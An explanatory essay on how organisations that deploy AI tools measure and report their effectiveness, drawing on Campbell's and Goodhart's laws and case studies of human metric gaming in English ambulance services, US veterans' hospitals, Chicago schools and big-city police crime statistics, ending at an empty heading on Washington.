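# Evaluation integrity when the deployer reports an AI system's effectiveness

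## Who deploys an AI tool, who measures it, and what counts as working

Police forces, hospitals and ministries use AI tools in their daily work, and many publish efficacy figures, which measure how well the tools perform. Examples are crimes solved, minutes saved per employee and days cut from a waiting list. The organisation that runs the tool, called the deployer, usually holds the data behind the figure and often calculates it too, while its budget and its leaders' reputations depend partly on the result. Evaluation integrity here means that the figure would have been much the same if nobody had stood to gain from it.

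### The parties and their interests

The vendor, the company that makes or sells the tool, gains sales from a good result. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a form of 23 open questions that US state and local agencies put to AI vendors before buying. Of 39 completed forms, 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 named a performance measure but gave no number for it. Agencies hoped the form would help them judge whether a product suited their needs, while vendors tended to see it as a way to advertise. One vendor said in an interview that it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on the product. A deployer may therefore start without any usable figure from the vendor, in which case its own figure is the first that anyone can read.

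The deployer has spent money and asked its staff to change how they work, so a good result protects the budget and vindicates whoever signed the contract. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's handbook on evaluation, gives learning and accountability as the two main reasons to evaluate, and acknowledges that balancing them can be difficult. A department needs to find out whether a tool works, but it also needs evidence of effectiveness for spending reviews, auditors and parliamentary committees.

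Front-line users, such as detectives, nurses and caseworkers, have mixed interests. They welcome a tool that saves them time, but publishing how much time it saves may lead to some of them losing their jobs. They also enter much of the data that others later use to judge the tool. The funder, such as a ministry or grant-maker, approved the spending and so also wants to see good results, but it keeps paying if the reported results are wrong.

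Evaluators also have interests. A contractor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client. An independent evaluator has a reason to criticize self-evaluation. For example, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that the makers of AI systems cannot credibly evaluate their own products, just as companies cannot credibly audit their own accounts. The argument may well be right, but it comes from Forum AI, a firm that builds evaluation systems and gains if readers accept it.

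### Accuracy, use and impact

Saying that a tool "works" can mean that its output is correct, that staff use it, or that the outcome people care about is better than it would have been without the tool (the counterfactual). Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

Suppose a police force buys a tool that reads burglary reports and flags those that look like the work of one offender. On old cases with a known offender, 90% of its flags are correct. Detectives open 95% of the flags they receive. The force gives the tool to half its stations, chosen at random, and after a year each half has handled 1,000 burglaries and solved 80. The tool is accurate and the staff use it, but it has not led to more burglaries being solved. Experienced detectives had already spotted most of the links, and the remaining flags only linked burglaries whose offender was still unknown.

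Now suppose that both halves had solved 60 burglaries per 1,000 the year before, and that a faster fingerprint laboratory raised both figures to 80. If the force had given the tool to every station at once, it would have seen only the increase, and could have truthfully announced that solved burglaries rose by a third after the tool arrived, even though the tool had no effect. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* warns that before-and-after comparisons give a weak estimate of what would have happened without the intervention, because other things may have changed in between.

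A large hospital trial found the same pattern. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) followed 93,326 chest X-rays at five English hospital trusts. Software examined each film for abnormalities, and on randomly chosen days it also moved suspicious films to the front of the queue for a human reader. A companion study, *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, reports that earlier tests found the software had high sensitivity (it catches most abnormal films) and high specificity (it clears most normal ones). Prioritisation cut the median wait for a radiology report from 47 hours to about 34. But the median wait for a CT scan, the next step towards a diagnosis, was 53 days with and without prioritisation. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with it and 46 without, a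 difference that chance could easily explain.

The result for scans is more precise, with a range from 7% shorter waits to 2% longer. Only 558 patients had a cancer diagnosis, so the range for time to diagnosis is wider, from 17% shorter to 16% longer. The trial also tested only the reordering of the queue, since the software read the films on all days. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that the reports came sooner but not soon enough, in hospitals with little spare capacity to arrange the next test. In an earlier study that some of them had worked on, a radiographer read the film at once and sent suspicious cases to a same-day scan, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. A hospital reporting on itself could have correctly published a cut of more than a quarter in reporting time, even though patients waited as long as before.

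In 1991, Fryback and Thornbury divided the efficacy of radiology into levels, from technical quality through diagnostic accuracy to changes in treatment, patients' health and costs to society. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* explains that success at a lower level is necessary for success at a higher one but does not guarantee it. Most research addresses the lower levels. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence on 173 radiology products certified for sale in Europe. Of the 421 papers they added to an earlier review, 57% examined diagnostic accuracy, about 24% examined a higher level, and only 45% were independent of the vendor.

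Cost and difficulty only partly explain why studies measure accuracy rather than health outcomes, which take longer to observe. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies and found none that measured patients' health, although several had enrolled thousands of patients in working clinics where researchers could have followed them up.

### The steps behind an efficacy figure

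Evaluating an AI tool involves choosing a measure, recording outcomes, choosing a comparison, doing the calculation and publishing the result. When the deployer reports on itself, everyone who carries out these steps works for it or answers to it. The table shows the steps for the burglary tool.

| Step | What is open to choice | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a measure | Burglaries solved, links found or hours saved | The force's managers, perhaps on the vendor's advice |
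| Record outcomes | Whether an incident goes down as a burglary, and whether it counts as solved | Officers and their supervisors |
| Choose a comparison | Last year, other stations, or a half chosen by lot | Managers, usually when they plan the roll-out |
| Calculate | Which months, stations and cases to include | The force's analysts, perhaps with the vendor's usage logs |
| Publish | Which results to release, when, and with what caveats | The force's leaders and press office |

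Many people create the outcome record, the data used to calculate the figure, before the calculation begins. An outside statistician brought in for the calculation can confirm the arithmetic without knowing how officers decided what to call a burglary.

Deployers also decide early, often by accident, what the tool's results can be compared with. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, last updated in July 2025, advises them to document precisely how the work runs before the tool arrives. It also notes that software gives them unusual control over who gets access and when. They can switch a tool on for only some staff, stagger the dates, or offer training to a random selection of users. A police force that switches the tool on everywhere on the same day loses the best comparison it could have had. An analyst can partly make up for this by using statistical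 methods to find similar stations elsewhere, but must then identify and adjust for the ways they differ from the force's own.

### Kinds of evaluation

Evaluations differ in how independent the evaluator is of the organisation that runs the tool. In a first-party evaluation, the organisation does the work itself. In a second-party evaluation, it chooses and pays a contractor to do the work. In a third-party evaluation, the evaluator is a body that the organisation neither chooses nor controls.

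Definitions of third-party or independent evaluation vary, and the looser ones make a deployer's evaluation look more independent than it is. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) counts as third-party any assessor from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so a hired consultancy can qualify. HM Treasury notes that British departments typically design their evaluations in-house and often contract out the fieldwork and analysis to "independent specialists". Because the department picks and pays the specialists, the evaluation is second-party, even if they are scrupulous. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test for AI evaluators in general. They must be able to use their own judgement on methods and publish without undue influence, and they must have the means to run the tests, repeat them and continue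 over time.

Who evaluates a tool is a separate question from how well the study can isolate the tool's effect. A randomised trial assigns the tool by chance, so the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, and any later difference larger than chance would produce is due to the tool. Pre-registration means publishing the outcome measures and the analysis plan before anyone sees the data. HM Treasury asks departments to document an evaluation's design before it begins, and pre-registration makes that document public so that outsiders can compare it with the final report. Together, randomisation and pre-registration remove most of the freedom to choose the measure, comparison and calculation. They do much less to prevent errors in how outcomes are recorded. If officers at stations with the tool start to record burglaries differently, randomisation will not correct the resulting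 error.

A deployer's randomised trial of its own use of a tool can be stronger evidence than an outsider's before-and-after comparison. In the chest X-ray trial, staff from all five hospital trusts deploying the tool worked with a university trials unit and helped to publish a finding of no benefit. The trial had random assignment, an entry in a public trial registry and academic partners, safeguards that the results in an ordinary press release lack.

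### The case for self-reporting

Deployers have good reasons to measure their own tools. They have the data, much of it confidential, which outsiders may struggle to get. BetterEvaluation's *Decide whether the evaluation will be done by an external team* notes that staff may see an external evaluator as an adversary, which makes information harder to obtain. Deployers also know the work. A detective can tell that a jump in solved cases in March came from one prolific burglar's confession, while an outside analyst may mistake it for a trend. Vedung, a scholar of evaluation, holds that evaluations meant to improve a programme are best done in-house, and that those meant to hold it to account should come from outside, preferably from an autonomous body. Problems arise when an organisation produces a figure for its own improvement and then publishes it as proof of success.

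The deployer also pays for the evaluation and bears the cost if the tool fails. The risk of failure gives it a reason to want the truth, but the expense of evaluation pushes it towards cheap methods. Heider, in *Independent versus self-evaluation*, writes that concern for business efficiency has made institutions hesitate to spend on evaluation at all. For a small, low-risk purchase, a light check by the buyer is probably enough, and HM Treasury's guidance allows for that.

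Rules seldom require more than self-assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found self-assessment in 90 of the 136 provisions it examined and the option of an independent third party in 30, with some provisions offering both. These rules cover general-purpose AI, and a hospital or a police force will have other overseers. Still, the UK government guidance on AI evaluation reports that few impact evaluations of AI tools have taken place, so without self-reported figures, many tools would have no figures at all.

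### Lying, and honest error that leans one way

A police commander can deliberately falsify crime figures by telling officers to record burglaries as lesser offences, one form of what criminologists call downgrading. But most of the danger in self-reporting doesn't require dishonesty. Suppose the force's analyst finds no improvement, suspects a mistake, checks the data and excludes a station that logged its cases late. If the first analysis had shown a large improvement, nobody would have looked for late entries. Each correction is defensible on its own, but the checking stops when the result is welcome. The resulting errors therefore lean towards showing improvement and accumulate over many reports, whereas random errors would tend to cancel out.

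Research on social programmes suggests that reported effects can be much larger when a programme's developer is involved in the study. In education, a summary from SREE (2020), a society for research on educational effectiveness, reports that studies conducted or funded by a programme's developer found effects 1.7 times as large, on average, as independent studies of the same programme. In criminology, *No Effects in Independent Prevention Trials* (Eisner, 2009) reviewed a similar gap and concluded that conflict of interest could not be ruled out as its cause. Other criminologists suggest that developers may simply deliver their own programmes better, in which case the larger effects are real. Because the education comparison holds the programme constant, it rules out the possibility that developers merely picked better programmes to study, but it leaves open how well each one was delivered.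 Under either explanation, the next buyer may get less than the published benefit, because the extra benefit either never existed or depended on the developer's careful delivery.

Developers are closer to vendors than to deployers, so the 1.7 figure does not apply to a police force measuring a tool it bought. The force has less to gain from sales and more to lose if the tool fails. It also controls the outcome record, which a developer visiting someone else's school or prison usually does not.

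## Why pressure on a number distorts the number

Control over the outcome record does little harm while nothing depends on the figure. In 1970s Chicago, vote counting had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any, yet people there trusted the census more. Donald Campbell, the American social scientist who drew this comparison, attributed this to how people used the numbers. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently ignored the census, so nobody had much reason to falsify it.

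### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Campbell generalized the observation into what is now called Campbell's law. The more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Both happened in Texarkana, where contractors who taught struggling pupils were paid according to each pupil's gain on a test. They taught the answers to questions on that test, so the teaching got worse and the scores no longer measured what the pupils had learned. An outside evaluator uncovered this. Campbell conceded that most of the evidence for the law was anecdotal.

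People often cite Goodhart's law for the same idea, but it began as a remark about monetary policy. Central banks had set targets for the money supply because its growth had tracked things they wanted to control, such as inflation. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that any regular pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart (2018) recalls the line as a humorous aside. The oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 would have weakened the old relationships anyway, but those relationships seemed to break down most severely for the measures that central banks had targeted.

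Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity may have been real. It held under the institutions of the time, and setting a target changes those institutions. Suppose that detectives who open more flags from the burglary tool also solve more cases, because the keenest detectives do both. If the force starts to reward opening flags, everyone will open them, and the count will no longer show which detectives are keen.

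### Paying for the part of a job that can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed mathematically how a reward can damage the work. In their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. The strain on the worker depends on the total effort, however it is divided. Workers also enjoy working up to a point, so on a fixed wage they still put in some effort and are willing to divide it as the employer asks.

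Now the employer adds a bonus for the measured task. An extra hour takes the same effort on either task but earns money on only one, so the worker gives all their attention to that one. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay no bonus, however accurate the measurement. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily check whether the work finished on time, but a bonus for punctuality would draw the builder away from courtesy and attention to detail.

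The result is this stark because the worker can shift effort freely between the two tasks. In a more general version, the best bonus is smaller when the tasks compete more for the worker's time and larger when doing one makes the other easier. A teacher can safely earn a bonus for basic skills if drilling them also makes reasoning easier to teach.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) gives an example of competing tasks at a major English hospital. The hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Clinical incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. An auditor who checked every new patient's waiting time could still have found no errors.

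### A model of effort and manipulation

Holmstrom and Milgrom note in passing that an agent's manipulation of the measure could take the place of random measurement error in their model. A smaller model is enough to show how real work and manipulation respond to pressure. An agent, such as the head of a burglary squad, produces e units of real results and adds m units of false ones, then reports the total, e + m. The agent's payoff is

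b(e + m) − e²/2 − km²/2 − pFm

Here b is the reward for each unit reported, whether it comes as a bonus, a larger budget or a promotion. Real work costs the agent e²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Manipulation costs km²/2, where k measures how difficult it is to falsify the record. An audit catches the manipulation with probability p, and the penalty is F for each false unit.

One more unit of real results takes effort worth e and earns b, so the agent keeps working until e = b. One more false unit also earns b, but it takes effort worth km and adds an expected penalty of pF, so the agent stops adding false units at m = (b − pF)/k. If pF is at least as large as b, false units bring no net gain, and m is zero.

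| Situation | b | k | pF | Real results, e | False results, m | Reported total | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Weak audit | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 20% |
| Strong audit | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Weak audit, double reward | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 27% |
| No audit, records easy to alter | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 67% |

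With no audit, a third of the reported result is manipulation. An expected penalty of 0.5 halves the manipulation, and an expected penalty of 1 removes it. If audits catch only one false unit in twenty, the penalty for each one caught must be at least twenty times the reward to remove manipulation.

Real results are the same in the first three rows, but the reported total falls from 1.5 to 1 as the audit gets stronger. A squad therefore seems to get worse when it is properly audited, and an unaudited squad doing the same work looks 50% better. This gives managers a reason to resist an audit even if they have never falsified anything themselves, because they may suspect it would lower the figure.

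Raising the reward increases both real and false results. Without an audit, they grow in proportion, so the false share stays at 1/(k + 1). With an audit of fixed strength, the false share rises with the reward, from 20% to 27% in the table. Checks that were adequate for an internal progress report may therefore be too weak once a budget depends on the same figure.

The last row is closest to a deployer's position. An agent who keeps the records can change a date or a category in seconds, and often nobody else has a copy to check them against. In that case k is low, and most of the reported result may be false.

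### Ambulances and emergency departments in England

From 2001 to 2005 the English government gave each part of the National Health Service a yearly rating of up to three stars, based mostly on a few key targets. Newspapers named the organisations that got no stars, and six of the chief executives of the first twelve hospitals to get none lost their jobs. The reward for a good number, b in the model, was very high, and the organisations supplied much of the data.

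Ambulance services had a key target of reaching 75% of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, describe how the Commission for Health Improvement, then the health inspectorate, found that staff at one service had "corrected" longer response times to less than eight minutes. The inspectorate then examined the records of every ambulance service in England. In accurate records, the number of calls declines fairly smoothly as response time increases, but some services' records had a spike at eight minutes and too few calls just after it.

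To test whether such a jump was larger than chance would produce, the inspectorate fitted a line to the number of calls answered between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes. It extended the line to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00, then compared the prediction with the recorded number. In most of the services with a marked jump, the recorded number fell outside the prediction's 95% confidence range. Altogether, about a third of the services had corrected their times.

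Bunching of this kind also appears in pollution readings reported just under a legal limit. It is a useful sign of gaming because an outsider can find it in the deployer's own data, but it needs checking because it can have other causes. One ambulance service's data had a spike at every whole minute because staff had rounded many of the times they typed in, which was poor record-keeping unrelated to the target.

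Checking for bunching also misses any manipulation that doesn't change the recorded times. The share of emergency calls classed as category A ranged from under 10% to over 50% across services, so some services were probably leaving out calls that others would have counted. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues put calls in a lower category if the ambulance was going to be late, though the inspectorate found hard evidence of this only once. In 2006, after whistle-blowers contacted the health service's fraud investigators, an audit found that six of the 31 services had misrecorded response times. Some had started the clock late, and some had changed the category of a call after the job was over.

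Being caught did not always stop the practice. Control-room staff at the Wiltshire service altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, up to three years after the inspectorate identified the service as one of the worst offenders. In the model's terms, the chance of detection (p) was well above zero, but the penalty (F) was too small.

Emergency departments had to treat and then discharge or admit patients within four hours. Bevan and Hood list several ways of meeting that target without improving the service:

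- Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when the government measured performance, which surveys by the British Medical Association revealed.
- Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until the department could be sure of seeing them within four hours. Inspectors found this practice, which also tied up ambulances that other patients needed.
- Under a separate target, patients had to be in a hospital bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission. Inspectors found that some hospitals had put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

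Researchers also found that waiting times peaked at four hours, but this is weaker evidence than the ambulance spikes. A doctor who knows that a deadline is close can finish treating a patient at three hours and fifty minutes, whereas an ambulance crew has less control over when it arrives. Patient surveys are stronger evidence than the four-hour peak. Officially, 96% of patients spent less than four hours in the department in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients surveyed said that they had. Patients may misremember how long they waited, and they may count from when they reached the hospital instead of when the official clock started. Counting from arrival is the better measure if the hospital kept them outside in an ambulance.

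England has since changed the ambulance target. According to the Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, services must now reach people with life-threatening conditions in an average of seven minutes, and the clock stops only when the most appropriate vehicle arrives. Changing a response time from 8:10 to 7:59 used to turn a failure into a success, but now it only takes eleven seconds off one call. The spike at the threshold should disappear, but a service can still start the clock late.

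### Waiting lists at US veterans' hospitals

In 2014 a retired doctor and other whistle-blowers alleged that the veterans' hospital system in Phoenix, Arizona, was hiding long waits. Its staff kept the appointment records, and the hospital director's performance rating and some of the doctors' pay depended partly on how long patients waited. The VA Office of Inspector General's interim report, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014), compared a random sample of appointments with the patients' medical records. Its final report, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), added more samples.

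| Measure of access to primary care | Reported figure | Inspectors' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait of 226 new patients, fiscal year 2013 | 24 days | 115 days |
| Share of those patients who waited over 14 days | 43% | 84% |
| All appointments within 7 days of the date the patient wanted, June to August 2013 | 86% | 59% |
| New patients seen within 14 days, August 2013 | 50% | 16% |

The booking system had a field for the date on which the patient wanted to be seen. In the simplest technique, schedulers found the next free appointment and entered its date in that field, which made the recorded wait zero days. Of 79 staff the inspectors interviewed, 30 said they had entered wrong dates this way. Eleven said they had "fixed" waits of more than 14 days, or been told to, by rebooking the same appointment with a later desired date.

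Other staff delayed recording the start of a patient's wait. Twenty-eight had made or received printouts of patients' details, which staff kept in desks for days or weeks before booking an appointment or adding the patient to the official waiting list. The inspectors visited hospitals unannounced so that nobody could destroy evidence or coach the staff, and they eventually found more than 3,500 veterans who were waiting for an appointment but were missing from the official list. The 115 days measure only the wait for a first primary care appointment. At least a quarter of the 226 patients in the first sample had received some care elsewhere in the Phoenix system, for example in the emergency room.

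The department later withdrew the director's $8,495 bonus and 1.5% pay rise. By August 2014 the inspectors had opened investigations at 93 sites and confirmed that manipulation was prevalent across the national system. As in Wiltshire, people had found the problem long before anyone faced a penalty for it, and the inspectors had warned about scheduling in 18 earlier reports since 2005. In May 2013 a senior official waived the yearly requirement for hospital directors to certify that they followed the scheduling rules.

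### Altered test answers in Chicago

Teachers sometimes handle the answer sheets that will be used to judge them. In *Rotten Apples*, Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003) looked for signs that teachers or administrators in Chicago's public schools had cheated on standardised tests, for example by altering pupils' answers. Their method combined two signs. One was a sharp rise in a class's scores that did not last into the next year, when the pupils had a different teacher. The other was an unlikely pattern of answers, such as many pupils in the class giving the same run of answers to consecutive questions.

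A good teacher may produce a large gain, and pupils who learned the same material may make the same mistakes, but the two together are much harder to explain innocently. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4–5% of elementary school classrooms each year, and that it responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. The estimate is a minimum because altering a few scattered answers would leave too faint a pattern to detect.

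### What targets achieved

In the model, the reward produces real effort as well as manipulation, and the English targets seem to have done the same. Three of 32 ambulance services met the eight-minute target in 2000–01, and 26 of 31 did by 2004–05. Wales and Scotland adopted the same target without public ratings, and both reached fewer than 60% of category A calls in time. Wales responded by lowering its target to 65% and then to 60%.

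According to Bevan and Hamblin, the inspectorate estimated that the most dramatic corrections raised a service's result by at most 6%, compared with improvements of up to 20% since 1999. If so, most of the gain was real, but the estimate covers only altered times. It leaves out calls that staff put in another category and clocks they started late, which Bevan and Hamblin find more troubling. The estimate also came from the body responsible for the star ratings in 2003, and Hamblin worked for that body's successor.

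The same records support Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction. In 2000–01 and every later year, only one service reached 75% of less urgent calls within eight minutes, which no target required. The separate target of 14 or 19 minutes for these calls counted for little in the ratings, and the number of services that met it fell from 18 in 2001–02 to 11 two years later.

The comparison between the nations of the United Kingdom is even more favourable for hospital waiting times. Bevan and Hood report that by March 2003 almost no patient in England had waited more than 12 months for a planned admission, compared with 10% of patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Bevan and Hamblin cite several studies, including a statistical analysis of England and Scotland by Carol Propper and colleagues, for the finding that waits fell dramatically in England while they at first grew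 longer in Wales and Scotland. Funding is unlikely to explain the difference, since Bevan's university, the LSE, notes in a summary of his research that funding levels remained broadly similar.

These comparisons use the waiting times hospitals reported, and English hospitals had the strongest reason to falsify them. In 2002, auditors spot-checked 41 English hospital organisations and found reporting errors at 19, and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. The Scottish figures left out large numbers of waiting patients, which biased the comparison against England. Falsification on the scale the auditors found could hardly explain the wide gap between England and Wales, so the English improvement was probably mostly real.

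In *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, Bevan (2009) answers no. Bevan and Hamblin add that people are unlikely to take a measure seriously if nobody has a reason to game it. They cite an experiment with 24 hospitals in Wisconsin, in which some had their quality scores published, some received their scores privately and some received none. The hospitals with published scores made significantly greater efforts to improve, and their managers were mainly concerned about the hospital's reputation. Bevan and Hamblin conclude from the English ratings that the government should have built in checks against gaming from the start.

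### Norms, fear and self-deception

The model's agent works only for a reward and feels no shame about cheating. Many professionals differ on both counts. Bevan and Hood give the example of St George's, a London hospital that twice drew attention to poor results in its own heart and lung transplant programme and then suspended it. If shame reduces the agent's payoff by g for each false unit, manipulation falls to (b − pF − g)/k, and a large enough g removes it without any audit. But g may not stay constant. Bevan and Hood suggest that honest managers who see others prosper by gaming learn what they lose by being honest, and some start to game too.

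The person who gains from a figure is often not the one who alters it, and the one who alters it may act out of fear. The Phoenix schedulers did not receive the director's bonus. Some of them told the inspectors that they had changed dates because of pressure from above to meet the goals, and 26 current and former staff complained of problems such as bullying, reprisals and fear of losing their jobs. The director had told a meeting of managers in 2012 that she wanted everyone to be very ethical, and that they should speak up if she ever asked them to break a rule. Managers later displayed posters throughout the hospital showing which clinics were meeting her goal. Police commanders who must defend their crime figures at performance meetings can pass pressure down in the same way, without ordering anyone to falsify a record. Fear also helps keep the manipulation hidden, because the staff who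 know about it are the least likely to report it.

The model also assumes that the agent knows which results are false. At Phoenix only about half of the primary care schedulers had finished their training, so some of the wrong dates may have been honest mistakes. Managers had a chart showing a steady fall in the wait for new patients, and little reason to question it. In June 2013 an administrative assistant asked why a veteran had been waiting more than 60 days when the latest figure on the wall was 36.8, and he advised checking the method before the director reported the numbers outside the hospital. A month later an ethics review recommended publishing the size of the waiting list alongside the successes, but the hospital did not do so at the time because some clinics were still introducing the list. A manager who sincerely believes such a chart expects no penalty, so a larger fine would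 have no effect, but an outside check of the records would still find the error.

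## How police forces have downgraded crimes

Police officers write the reports that become crime figures, and their commanders have to answer for the totals. New York, Los Angeles and Washington all published falling crime figures that insiders or journalists later challenged. There is good evidence that police in each city recorded some serious crimes as minor ones, but it is less clear how much this distorted the trend.

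### From a call to a published figure

The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) describes how police in Washington record crimes. A dispatcher logs a resident's call for help. An officer goes to the scene, does a preliminary investigation and writes a report that classifies the incident by offence. A sergeant or lieutenant checks the report and the classification, and some offences also go to a watch commander or a specialist branch. Once a supervisor approves the report, its data go into the department's daily crime reports and a public website called Crime Cards.

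The department publishes figures for nine categories of offence, including homicide, robbery and burglary. It counts each incident once, under its most serious offence. An incident is therefore left out of the public total if its most serious recorded offence falls outside the nine categories, even though the report still exists.

| Step | How the count can fall | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Call | Several crimes go under one number | A Washington supervisor took three burglaries for one event |
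| Officer's report | The officer writes no report, or the victim gives up | Retired New York commanders described colleagues discouraging victims |
| Classification | The officer chooses a lesser offence | Washington burglaries became unlawful entry and theft |
| Supervisor's approval | A superior asks for a lesser offence | A Washington shooting that hit nobody became "endangerment with a firearm" |
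| Later edits | Someone changes the offence after the officer submits the report | Washington officers said this could happen without their knowledge |
| Publication | The force leaves a category out of its public figures | Washington's daily figures omit felony assault |

The three burglaries happened close together in August 2025. The supervisor believed the calls concerned a single event and told the dispatcher to record them under one complaint number. The dispatcher questioned the instruction, and the department then recorded all three. Staff told the inspectors that such cases were uncommon, and this one looks like an honest mistake, but the correction depended on the dispatcher noticing it.

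These methods leave different traces. If an officer records a crime as too minor an offence, the written account of the incident usually survives, and an auditor can compare it with the recorded offence. If the officer writes no report, an auditor who samples reports won't find the crime. The only trace may be the emergency call, if the victim made one instead of walking into a police station. Inspectors in England and Wales therefore start from the calls when they measure a force's recording rate, the share of reported crimes that it records.

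Reclassifying a crime is often correct. Witnesses withdraw their stories, and video may show that a reported robbery was an argument over a debt. But honest corrections should sometimes move an offence into a more serious category. If nearly all changes move offences into less serious categories, and most put them just outside the published ones, an auditor has reason to look further.

### New York and CompStat

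The New York City Police Department introduced CompStat in 1994, a management system in which commanders use recent crime data to decide where to send officers, then explain the results to their superiors. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General lists its four principles as accurate and timely information, rapid deployment, effective tactics and continuing follow-up. In New York, senior officers followed up at headquarters by questioning precinct commanders about their figures in front of colleagues. Police forces across the United States copied the system, and Washington adopted parts of it from 2002.

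Recorded crime in New York fell steeply in the years that followed. In 2008, John Eterno, a retired New York police captain, and Eli Silverman, a political scientist, sent questionnaires about the reliability of the figures to retired officers who had been captains or above. Nearly 500 replied, and more than a hundred said they knew of crime reports that colleagues had changed unethically because of pressure from CompStat.

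Some described commanders who went to crime scenes and persuaded victims to drop complaints or change their accounts. Others described officers who searched eBay for a cheaper version of a stolen item. In New York, stealing property worth more than $1,000 is generally grand larceny, one of the seven major crimes that the department tracks, so recording a stolen camera's value as $900 instead of the owner's estimate of $1,100 keeps the theft out of the major crime count.

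Eterno and Silverman later surveyed retired officers of every rank and received almost 2,000 replies. About half of those who had retired since 2002 reported personal knowledge of manipulated crime reports. The surveys are good evidence that the practice was widely known, and retired officers could describe it without risking their careers. The surveys cannot measure how many reports officers changed, because many respondents may remember the same incident, and officers with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

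Recordings from one precinct supplied more direct evidence. Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in Brooklyn's 81st Precinct, secretly taped roll calls and conversations with supervisors in 2008 and 2009, then took his concerns about crime reports to the department's auditors. On 31 October 2009, after Schoolcraft left work early, police officers entered his apartment and took him to a hospital, which held him in its psychiatric ward for six days. The *Village Voice* began publishing the recordings in 2010. It later obtained an internal police report, completed in 2010, which confirmed that officers in the precinct had deliberately under-recorded crime. Investigators found missing, altered and misclassified reports in cases that included gunpoint robberies.

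In 2011 New York's police commissioner, Raymond Kelly, appointed a committee of former federal prosecutors to review how the department audited its crime statistics. The department's auditors had been finding errors in only about 1.5% of the reports they sampled, but the errors tended to make crimes look less serious. David Kelley and Sharon McCarthy (2013), who wrote the committee's report, concluded that misclassification could have an appreciable effect on some published crime rates. They also found the checks for missing reports too weak, and urged the department to check more emergency calls to see whether officers had filed the required reports.

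A low error rate can still distort a trend. If 100,000 major crimes happen in each of two years, and officers downgrade none in the first year and 1.5% in the second, the force can report a 1.5% fall. But an error of that size could not have produced New York's decline over two decades. In *The City That Became Safe* (2012), the criminologist Franklin Zimring compared police figures with health department records of homicides and insurers' records of stolen cars, which fell about as steeply as the police counts. Eterno and Silverman replied with hospital data on assaults, which had not followed the fall in recorded assaults. Both can be right, because officers have far more discretion in recording an assault than a homicide or the theft of an insured car.

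### Los Angeles

In August 2014 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the Los Angeles Police Department had classified nearly 1,200 violent crimes as minor offenses in the year to September 2013. Reporters had compared the offense codes with officers' written summaries and found stabbings and severe beatings coded as simple assaults. Almost all the errors concerned aggravated assault, the American category for attacks that involve a weapon or cause serious injury. Correct coding would have raised the department's count of aggravated assaults by almost 14%.

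The department said the errors were inadvertent and the federal rules for classifying crimes were complicated. Current and former officers told the reporters that commanders were under intense pressure to meet targets for reducing crime. Both accounts could be true, because honest errors can favour the result that superiors want.

Both later counts were larger. In 2015 the *Times* used a computer program to search the summaries for signs of serious violence, and estimated that the department had misclassified about 14,000 serious assaults between 2005 and 2012. That December the department's inspector general put the number at more than 25,000 for 2008 to 2014. Correcting those errors would have raised recorded aggravated assaults by about 36%.

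An undercount of this size makes a city look safer than it is, but its effect on the trend depends on whether the share of crimes left out changes. If N violent crimes happen in a year and the police leave out a share d of them, the published count is (1 − d)N. If d stays the same from year to year, the count is too low, but its yearly percentage change is correct.

Suppose that d grows from 10% to 20% while the published count falls by 35%. The true count has then fallen by only about 27%, to 0.65 × 0.9 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 73% of its old level. In Los Angeles, the *Times* corrected for the errors and found that serious violence had still declined over the period.

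### Accusations in Washington

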